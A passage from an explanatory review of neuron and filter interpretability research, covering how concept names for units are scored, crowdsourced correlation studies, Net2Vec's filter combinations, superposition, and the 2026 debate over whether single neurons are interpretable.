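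The researchers acknowledge that passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so they also tested the measures on units whose concept is known, mostly output units that had learned one category each. They scored every unit with every name. A measure would get 1 if it scored all the correct pairs above all the incorrect ones, and close to 0 if it ranked them at random. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87. IoU got 0.81, perhaps because it needs a threshold and so discards the strength of the response. Recall got 0.80, even though it fails a sanity check. Output units may also behave differently from filters in the middle of a network, so this ranking is less secure than the argument about rare concepts.

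### Asking people whether the concept is present

A human study can use correlation if people label images instead of judging a set of top images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, showed online workers a proposed name and 15 images, and asked them to select the images in which the concept was present. The workers knew nothing about the filter. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the answers and the filter's activations:

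ρ = average of (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each list.

Cost is the obstacle to having workers check a name against every image. A worker's answers for 15 images cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image, so three answers for each of the 50,000 validation images would cost $600 per name. A study of a few thousand filters could cost about a million dollars.

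### Choosing which images to show

Showing people a random sample of images works badly for rare concepts, though it would be cheaper. Each ImageNet category appears in 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so a random sample of 180 would contain none from a given category about 84 percent of the time, leaving the correlation undefined.

Importance sampling solves this by choosing informative images more often and giving each one less weight. The best rule is to choose each image with probability proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation, |(aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c)|. This favours images that show the concept and strongly activate the filter. Since cᵢ is unknown before the study, the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. They also drew a fifth of the images at random, so that every image had some chance of appearing.

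The weight of each image is p/q, its probability under random sampling divided by its probability under the new rule. Suppose 1 percent of the images show a dog, and the new rule raises their share to 50 percent of the images people see. Each dog image then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In a sample of 100 images, the weights of the 50 dog images add up to 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the estimated share of dogs is 1 in 100, which matches the true share.

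According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept, so the method helps least with patterns that people would find hardest to describe. With 180 images per unit, the average error in the correlation fell from 68 to 9 percent for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts it could barely recognise, the error was still 27 percent.

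### Pooling unreliable answers

Even small error rates make labels very unreliable when a concept is rare. In a trial with known ImageNet labels, workers gave the wrong answer about 23 percent of the time. Suppose one worker with this error rate labelled all 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 of them. The worker would correctly mark about 38 of these images and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Even if the filter matched the concept perfectly, its correlation with these labels would be only 0.04. A majority vote of three such workers would still be wrong 13 percent of the time.

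Real workers are probably better than this on easy images, since few people would mistake a lake for a dog. But importance sampling gives more weight to mistakes on images without the concept. In the dog example, marking a lake as a dog counts 99 times as much as overlooking a dog.

The researchers' remedy is to calculate how likely it is that the concept is present, given the answers. Let π be the probability before anyone answers, η the error rate, and y the number of "yes" answers from m people. By Bayes' rule:

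P(present | answers) = π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ / [π(1 − η)ʸηᵐ⁻ʸ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ʸ]

Suppose two out of three people say that an image shows a dog. The study used π = 0.05 and η = 0.23.

1. If there is a dog, the probability of these answers is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.136.
2. If there is no dog, it is 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.041.
3. The probability of a dog is therefore 0.05 × 0.136 / (0.05 × 0.136 + 0.95 × 0.041) = 0.15.

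A majority vote would count this image as a dog, but the calculation gives only a 15 percent chance, because dogs are rare and a two-to-one vote is often wrong. The researchers also tried replacing the fixed 0.05 with SigLIP's estimate for each image. The last column of the table shows the result if that estimate is 0.60.

| "Yes" answers | Average | Majority vote | Bayes, prior of 0.05 | Bayes, prior of 0.60 |
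|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently and equally often on every image. A wolf that looks like a dog will fool several people, and the formula will then overstate the certainty of their answers. The researchers tried a version in which the error rate varied between images, but it did slightly worse.

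Pooling answers in this way cut the number needed to about a third. The researchers tested five names for each of 200 units, using 180 images per name and three people per image. With pooling and importance sampling, this cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

A preprint of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), gave more optimistic figures. Importance sampling cut the cost by a factor of about 30 and pooling by a factor of about 5, which together reduced it from $108,000 to $720. The preprint's trial used five units with clear concepts, such as lizards, and found an error rate of 13 percent. The final trial used ten units and found more errors, so the main study needed twice as many images and three people per image instead of two. The error rate depends on the names and the workers, so a new study should measure its own.

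### Which naming methods did best

The 200 units were 100 randomly chosen filters from the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 neurons from a late layer of a vision transformer. The researchers first used SigLIP instead of human judges to score eight naming methods, and kept the five best. Network Dissection was not among them, probably because its list of concepts lacks the animal species that units in the late layers of ImageNet models respond to.

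Five methods reached the human study: CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. INVERT picks the category whose images are best separated from other images by the filter's activations. Describe-and-Dissect has a language model describe the images that activate the filter most strongly. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its hypotheses. Linear Explanations looks for a weighted sum of concepts that predicts the activations on all images, though in this study it could use only one concept.

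These are the average correlations, with each way of setting the prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, fixed prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
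| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It also had the highest scores in the preprint, 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.24 for the transformer, when SigLIP set the prior. The researchers' explanation, which fits the black-dog example, is that it is the only one of the five methods designed to describe the whole range of activations. The methods that use language models tended to produce descriptions that were too specific and varied more in quality.

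Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than it appears in the table. The method used a SigLIP model to find its names, so a prior from SigLIP may favour it. With the fixed prior, its lead is not statistically significant for either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43). A test that directly compared the two names for each unit might have been more sensitive. The language-model methods used GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and current models might write better names.

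The trial also raises the question of whether this task needs people. SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per name with the fixed prior, more than the 540 collected in the main study. With 540 answers, combining them with SigLIP's estimates was better than using either alone. However, the trial used names of ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognises well. People might have a much larger advantage with a name like "the shiny edge of a curved surface".

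### Synonyms and fixed lists

People can also recognise a correct name that isn't on a fixed list, such as "couch" for a filter whose images are labelled "sofa". An automatic check that compares words will mark "couch" as wrong.

In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) describe LaViSE, a method that can name filters with words outside the labelled list. They train a small network to convert a layer's activations for a labelled region into a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings. To name a filter, LaViSE searches a vocabulary of 400,000 words for those whose vectors are closest to the network's output. It can therefore suggest "stadium" even if the training labels include only "football".

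At least three workers judged each filter's name by looking at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. They also compared the names from LaViSE and Network Dissection side by side.

| Filters | Network Dissection, precision | LaViSE, precision | Preferred Network Dissection | Preferred LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on scenes | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, trained on everyday photographs | 0.42 | 0.70 | 12% | 49% |
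| ResNet-50, last stage | 0.24 | 0.46 | 18% | 42% |
| ResNet-50, one stage earlier | 0.20 | 0.26 | 12% | 28% |

The gap in precision was smallest for the network trained on scenes, where both methods used Broden, the dataset built for Network Dissection. This suggests that much of Network Dissection's lower precision on the other networks comes from unsuitable lists of concepts.

Yang and colleagues say that human scores were generally higher than automatic ones because people also accept synonyms, but their results only partly support this. For the two ResNet-50 layers, people judged that LaViSE's top five words covered 58 and 47 percent of the filters' concepts, compared with 23 and 11 percent according to the labels. For one ResNet-18 the two figures were almost equal, and for another the human figure was lower (16 percent compared with 27). Accepting synonyms can't lower a score, so people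 must also have rejected some matches that counted as correct under the labels.

LaViSE can also misname a filter in a way that its human test could not reveal. It names a filter by combining the activations of all the filters in the layer, giving more weight to those that respond in the same places. If a filter responds to fur and the heavily weighted filters respond to dogs' faces, the combined activations may produce "dog". Workers who see highlighted dogs will agree, because they judge only the images with the strongest activations. The crowdsourced correlation test would be a better check, since it also lets people interpret the name for themselves.

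### What a low correlation can mean

Even the best method in the crowdsourced study averaged only about 0.2. Squaring this gives 0.04, so a typical name accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a unit's activations. That sounds like failure, but correlation also depends on how common the concept is. Let g be the share of images with the concept, and let d be the gap between the average activations with and without it, measured in standard deviations within each group. If both groups vary equally:

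ρ = d√(g(1 − g)) / √(1 + d²g(1 − g))

For a concept in 10 percent of images, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a gap of 0.7 standard deviations. For a concept in 1 percent of images, the gap is 2.1, and for one in 0.1 percent, it is 6.5. A filter could therefore clearly separate a rare concept from everything else and still have a correlation of 0.2. Researchers should report how common each concept is and be careful when comparing filters whose concepts differ in frequency.

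A bad name is the easiest cause of a low score to test for, because a better name for the same filter will score higher. If the names from all five methods score close to zero, the cause may be something else, though all five methods could have missed the right concept.

Noisy raters lower the correlation even for a perfect name. Low agreement between raters is one sign of noise. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the main study, kappa was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 names and 0.19 for the transformer names. In the trial with known labels, the workers reached 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on some of the same material, so more careful raters would clearly help. But low agreement can also come from the names themselves, because MAIA sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could look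 for in an image.

The filter may also have no single concept. One ResNet-50 filter in the study responded to both trains and invertebrates, so neither name could describe it fully. However, responding to two concepts would not by itself lower the correlation to 0.2. If a filter responded equally to two unrelated concepts, each in 1 percent of images, and to nothing else, either name would still score 0.70. It would take about 20 such concepts to lower the score to 0.2. Scores that low more likely reflect many weak responses with no clear theme, often together with poor names and rating errors. By contrast, several transformer neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to mountain goats.

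Allowing longer descriptions helps show whether one concept is enough to describe a filter. With SigLIP as the judge, Linear Explanations scored an average of 0.24 for ResNet-50 filters when limited to one concept, and 0.38 when allowed several, usually four or five. The test images were new, so the extra concepts must have captured something real about the filters. But a longer description doesn't always mean that a filter is polysemantic. One filter's description began with snowmobiles, skis and sleds, which a person might group as "things that slide on snow", but that concept was probably not on the list the method chose from.

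## Whether a concept sits in one filter or in a combination of filters

Every filter in a layer can fail a test for "wheel" even though the layer as a whole encodes wheels. Suppose two filters give these activations for four regions of equal size in a street scene:

| Region | Filter A | Filter B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Clock | 7 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Face | 1 | 7 | −6 | 8 |
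| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filter A responds to wheels, but it responds slightly more to clocks, so any threshold low enough to include wheels also includes clocks. Its IoU with "wheel" is at most 0.5. Its top-activating images would all show clocks, and people who studied them would predict that the filter doesn't respond to wheels. Filter B hardly responds to wheels.

Yet A − B is above 3 only for the wheel. A filter in the next layer computes a weighted sum of maps, so it could calculate A − B − 3, which is positive for the wheel and negative for everything else. The same two filters also encode the other objects, since B − A is above 3 only for the face and A + B is above 10 only for the clock.

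A weighted combination of filters, such as A − B, is called a direction because its weights, here (1, −1), point a particular way in a space with one axis per filter. A single filter is the direction with a weight of 1 on that filter and 0 on all the others. Human tests work for directions too, because a weighted sum of activation maps is itself a map that researchers can threshold or use to rank images.

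### Polysemantic units and superposition

Both filters in the example are polysemantic. The best-known real case is a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) uses this case to introduce the problem.

A common explanation for such units is superposition, which means that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction. *Net2Vec* supports a similar idea by noting that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. The drawback of superposition is that concepts can interfere with each other. If a wheel and a face overlapped and their activations added up, unit A would be at 7 and unit B at 8. A + B would be 15, and the network would detect a clock that isn't there. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur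 together.

A concept can also involve several filters without any superposition. In an essay on distributed representations, Anthropic distinguishes this case, called composition, from superposition, using coloured shapes as the example. If one filter responds to red and another to circles, a red circle activates both. People could predict each filter's responses well, though neither filter would pass a test for "red circle". With superposition, the individual filters would also look confusing. A failed test for one concept therefore doesn't show whether a network uses composition or superposition.

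### Learning the weights

*Net2Vec* measures how much better a combination of filters matches a concept than the best single filter does. It mostly uses AlexNet, along with the 682 Broden concepts that have labelled regions. For each concept, the procedure is:

1. Apply Network Dissection's 0.5 percent threshold to every filter's map, so that each position is either "on" or "off".
2. Give each filter k a weight wₖ, and add up the weights of the filters that are on at each position.
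3. Convert the sum z into a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and keep the positions above one half.
4. Adjust the weights on training images until the resulting mask matches the labelled region as well as possible.
5. Calculate the IoU on images that played no part in the training.

For a fair comparison, the researchers also choose the best single filter on the training images and score it on the new ones. The training gives extra weight to pixels that show the concept, since there are usually few of them. For a concept that fills 5 percent of the image on average, missing a pixel that shows it is penalized 19 times as heavily as including a pixel that doesn't.

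In the street scene, with a threshold of 5, filter A is on for the wheel and the clock, and filter B is on for the clock and the face. Weighting A by 1 and B by −2 gives sums of 1 for the wheel, −1 for the clock, −2 for the face and 0 for the road. After the sigmoid, only the wheel is above one half, at 0.73.

No weights would work for the clock. Its sum is the two weights added together, so at least one weight must be positive for the sum to be positive, and that weight's filter would then also mark the wheel or the face. Subtracting a constant from the sum would solve this, but the formula doesn't include one. *Net2Vec* may therefore underestimate how well combinations can do.

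### The gain over a single filter

On average, combinations of filters performed better than the best single filter in every layer, by a factor of up to four for colours. *Net2Vec* also found that combining filters improved results two- to fourfold for networks trained on labelled images, and five- to sixfold for networks trained without labels, for example by tracking moving objects. This suggests that networks trained without labels spread Broden's concepts over more filters.

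A fourfold gain can still leave a poor match, as when the IoU rises from 0.03 to 0.12. Part of the gain comes from the size of the masks. Each filter marks only 0.5 percent of positions, while a combination can mark everything that any of its filters marks. For example, colours appear in nearly every Broden image. If the 11 colours divide the pixels between them, an average colour fills 9 percent, and a single filter's IoU for that colour can't exceed about 0.5/9 = 0.06. A combination could exceed this limit even if each of its filters responded only to that colour.

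*Net2Vec* includes a second test that avoids this problem. It averages each filter's activations over the image and uses a weighted sum of the averages to decide whether the image contains the concept. It uses no masks, and it does include a constant. The table gives the share of concepts for which a combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
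|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the concept's region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether it is in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These shares are less impressive than they look, because a combination can always match the best filter by giving every other filter a weight of zero. It does worse only when training fails. *Net2Vec* attributes most of these failures to concepts with very few training images or to objects that fill less than 1 percent of the image, so the failures are not good evidence that those concepts sit in a single filter.

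To estimate how many filters a concept needs, the researchers kept only the filters with the largest weights in AlexNet's fifth layer and retrained the weights. For locating a concept in an image, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For deciding whether a concept is present, scenes needed about 15 filters, and most other kinds of concept stopped improving by 50. The layer has 256 filters, so an object typically involves a small share of them. The figure for colours is probably too high, because covering large areas takes many small masks.

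The filters that match a concept best on their own also tend to get the largest weights in a combination. From the third layer on, this correlation was significant for about 80 percent of concepts. Testing filters one at a time is therefore a reasonable way to find the main contributors to a concept, though it can't show how much of the concept they leave out.

### Filters that several concepts share

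*Net2Vec* also counts how many concepts have the same best filter. In the first layer, about 15 percent of filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts each, while many filters in other layers were never the best match for any concept.

Some concepts must share a best filter, because there are 682 concepts and only 64 filters in the first layer, an average of 10.7 concepts per filter. Every concept is assigned a best filter, even if the match is terrible. A filter shared by several concepts isn't necessarily polysemantic. One fifth-layer filter matched sheep, horses and cows, and the highlighted regions suggest that it responds to the torso of a grazing animal. People could learn that pattern from examples, even though a count of labels would show three concepts.

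Among the weights learned for finding regions, the direction for "wheel" was closest to the one for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86 (1 means identical), and "dog" was closest to "cat", at 0.81. So directions have some of the same ambiguities as filters. If someone correctly predicted how the "wheel" direction responds to photographs of bicycles, it would be hard to tell which of the two concepts they had recognised.

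### What the strongest responses hide

In *Net2Vec*, the best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many images of dogs, usually because no activation in the image reached the threshold. Computing IoU from areas summed over the whole dataset hides these failures. Showing only the strongest responses also hides them, since the same filters look convincing there.

The proposed remedy is to sort the images by IoU, leave out those that score zero, and show one from each tenth of the remaining range. For "dog" and "airplane", the masks from learned combinations of filters were informative for most examples, including those from the lowest tenth, while the masks from single filters made sense only in the higher tenths. Leaving out the images that score zero favours single filters, so the true difference is probably larger. However, the researchers judged the masks themselves, on two concepts.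 Showing the same range of images to independent judges would be a better test.

### Finding directions without labels

*Net2Vec* needs someone to choose and label a concept first. Other methods learn a set of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations alone. One of them, non-negative matrix factorisation, describes each list of activations as a sum of a few fixed directions, each multiplied by an amount that can't be negative. For example, the overlapping wheel and face gave activations of (7, 8), which is one wheel, (6, 1), plus one face, (1, 7).

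A sparse autoencoder does something similar with a much larger dictionary of directions, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. Researchers hope each direction will represent one recognisable thing, even where the units are polysemantic.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately and still find the wrong directions. The activations (7, 8) also equal 0.95 clocks plus 0.33 faces. These amounts add up to 1.28, while those in the correct description add up to 2. Many autoencoders are trained to keep this total small, so training would favour the wrong description.

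Learned directions also need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative, such as an untrained network.

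### Units and directions in front of human judges

The most direct human comparison of single filters with combinations of filters first appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), with 15,720 answers from a pool of 560 participants. The published version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), has 481 participants, 392 of whom passed the checks. It replaces an experiment on synthetic images with a test of a second network, VGG-16.

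Each person completed 40 forced-choice trials, either with single units or with learned directions. To pair each unit with a direction, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the unit most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, ranked images by their activation along it, and used the top ones as examples.

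The second and third experiments made it harder to choose by elimination. If the strongly activating images showed monkeys, the researchers looked for weakly activating images that also showed monkeys, or at least animals from the same broader category. Here are the shares of correct choices:

| Experiment | Network | Single units | Learned directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, original task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
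| II, matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| III, matched categories | VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments. Matching the categories nearly doubled the difference for ResNet-50, which suggests that the process of elimination had hidden part of the advantage in the first experiment. After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues concluded that matching had only partly removed this shortcut.

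The margins of error, about ±1.5 points, are probably too small, because they are the size expected from about 2,600 independent answers, but each person gave 40 answers. The direction of the result is still convincing because it appeared three times, with different people and two networks.

The way the researchers chose the directions limits what the result means. If a unit responds mostly to snow and sometimes to dogs, the direction that is most often strongest will probably be the one for snow, so participants see a cleaner version of the unit's main theme. The result shows that there is usually a clearer direction close to a unit, but not that the other nine directions are clear or that people could understand everything the layer encodes. A third group of participants who judged random directions would have been a useful control.

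Colin and colleagues tested whether the network uses the directions. They set each direction to zero on its top images and measured how far the correct class's score fell, then did the same for the units. The 2024 version of their paper reported that models rely significantly more on the directions. In the latest version, the difference is not significant for ResNet-50 (p = 0.36) and is small but significant for VGG-16. So the directions are easier to understand than the units and matter about as much to the network's output.

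### Layers and networks

Accuracy with directions rose with layer depth, with a correlation of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16. With single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of directions grows in deeper layers, which fits the idea that later layers encode more concepts and more complex ones. But finding a significant correlation only with directions doesn't by itself show that the correlations differ. A rough comparison of them gives p = 0.09 for ResNet-50 and p = 0.34 for VGG-16, so more data is needed to establish that the advantage grows with depth.

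The choice between units and directions also affected which network looked easier to understand. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were practically tied with units, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points with directions. The reported p-value of 0.016 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03.

The proposed explanation is that ResNet-50 spreads its concepts over more units, so tests of single units underestimate it. Colin and colleagues measured this spread by applying the Hoyer metric to the weights of each direction. The metric is 1 when a direction is a single unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50, which is the value for a direction with equal weights on 195 units in a layer of 512. For VGG-16 it was 0.45, which corresponds to 166 units. By this measure, neither network comes close to one concept per unit, and the difference between them is modest. These scores are also only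 indirect evidence of superposition, because composition would spread directions over several units too.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also found that directions in AlexNet were significantly more interpretable than single units. It used principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and these strongly affected how the network functioned. A layer can't have more principal components than units, so directions can be clearer than units even without superposition, where a layer stores more concepts than it has units.

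### From good performance to single units

Freiesleben argues that the belief in concept-detecting units rests on three assumptions: that networks perform tasks people solve with concepts, that networks must therefore have learned the same concepts, and that each concept must have its own place in the network. He accepts that networks perform well but doubts that the rest follows.

He finds the evidence for human concepts mixed. Parts of a trained network often work well in a new task with little extra training, so they must have captured patterns that are useful beyond the original dataset. One method also finds a direction that separates images with a concept from images without it, then tests whether moving a network's activations along that direction changes the network's answers. The results indicate that classifiers use red to recognise fire engines.

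Noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, which would be hard to explain if the network relied only on the features that people use. Networks can also use a human concept for the wrong purpose, as when one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A snow filter in such a network could pass every test with human judges while detecting little about the wolves themselves.

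Freiesleben considers the last step, from human concepts to single units, the weakest. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet, while as many as 37 units match "airplane". He also cites experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in particular classes during training sometimes improved the networks' performance. These experiments are good evidence that networks don't need specialised units, but ordinary networks may still use the ones they have.

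Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would barely affect ResNet's ability to recognise airplanes, but he bases this on the small average effect of removing units in earlier work. If the 37 units carry overlapping information, removing one should change little, even if removing all of them would change a lot. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 units together, their network could hardly recognise ski resorts. This supports a middle position, in which single units make real contributions but a concept depends on a group of them. Freiesleben would not count that as representation in single units. He says he would accept that single units represent concepts if shown a network in which units respond to human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in its predictions.

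### The 2026 case for single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case for superposition. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, attributes most polysemantic neurons in vision networks to ordinary faults in how the networks learned.

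In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector in GoogLeNet whose output seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored information about cars in a combination of those neurons, and that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses the combination. This is a serious objection, and it applies to other directions too. In the street scene, A − B separates wheels from everything else, but the network uses that information only if a later filter calculates something like A − B.

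Cammarata also retrained GoogLeNet with newer design features that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the retrained one. Among versions whose sizes varied 300-fold, the smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons should instead use the same neuron for unrelated concepts, so this is evidence against superposition, at least for this design.

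These results are hard to reconcile with the human tests. GoogLeNet's units were as predictable as those of any other network in the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, and people found directions clearer than units in the newer ResNet-50. The human tests sampled units from many layers and used extreme images, so they could easily have missed a problem in GoogLeNet's last layer. Running the forced-choice test on units and directions in the retrained network would show whether people still find directions clearer there.

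The essay's most quoted figure, that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main job, is about a language model, Qwen3-32B, not a vision network. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 7 percent of these cases have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included, so the threshold problem applies here too.

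Other studies of language models support parts of this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity with about as few active parts as sparse autoencoders can. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in another language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A second model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, an easy contrast much like a forced choice between extreme images. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

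Their figure for weak activations does not hold for every model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent of its neurons active for each piece of text, and the largest 21.5 percent. Despite the smaller share, the largest model needed about twenty times as many active neurons, which leaves far more to interpret.

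*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons contribute to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John" in the output, which is also the name of the fourth Gospel's author. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

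This figure doesn't rule out neurons that contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. That looks more like composition than superposition, because the fact is spread out but its parts are understandable. *Part 2* of the study adds that single neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Freiesleben finds this kind of intervention missing from most work on units.

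For filters, it could also be useful to look at how later layers use the response. A filter whose top-activating images show cat faces and car fronts looks polysemantic. If later layers used its response only as a sign of two round, shiny things side by side, it would have a single role that people could learn to predict. If they used it as evidence for cats in some images and for cars in others, it would be polysemantic in its effects as well.
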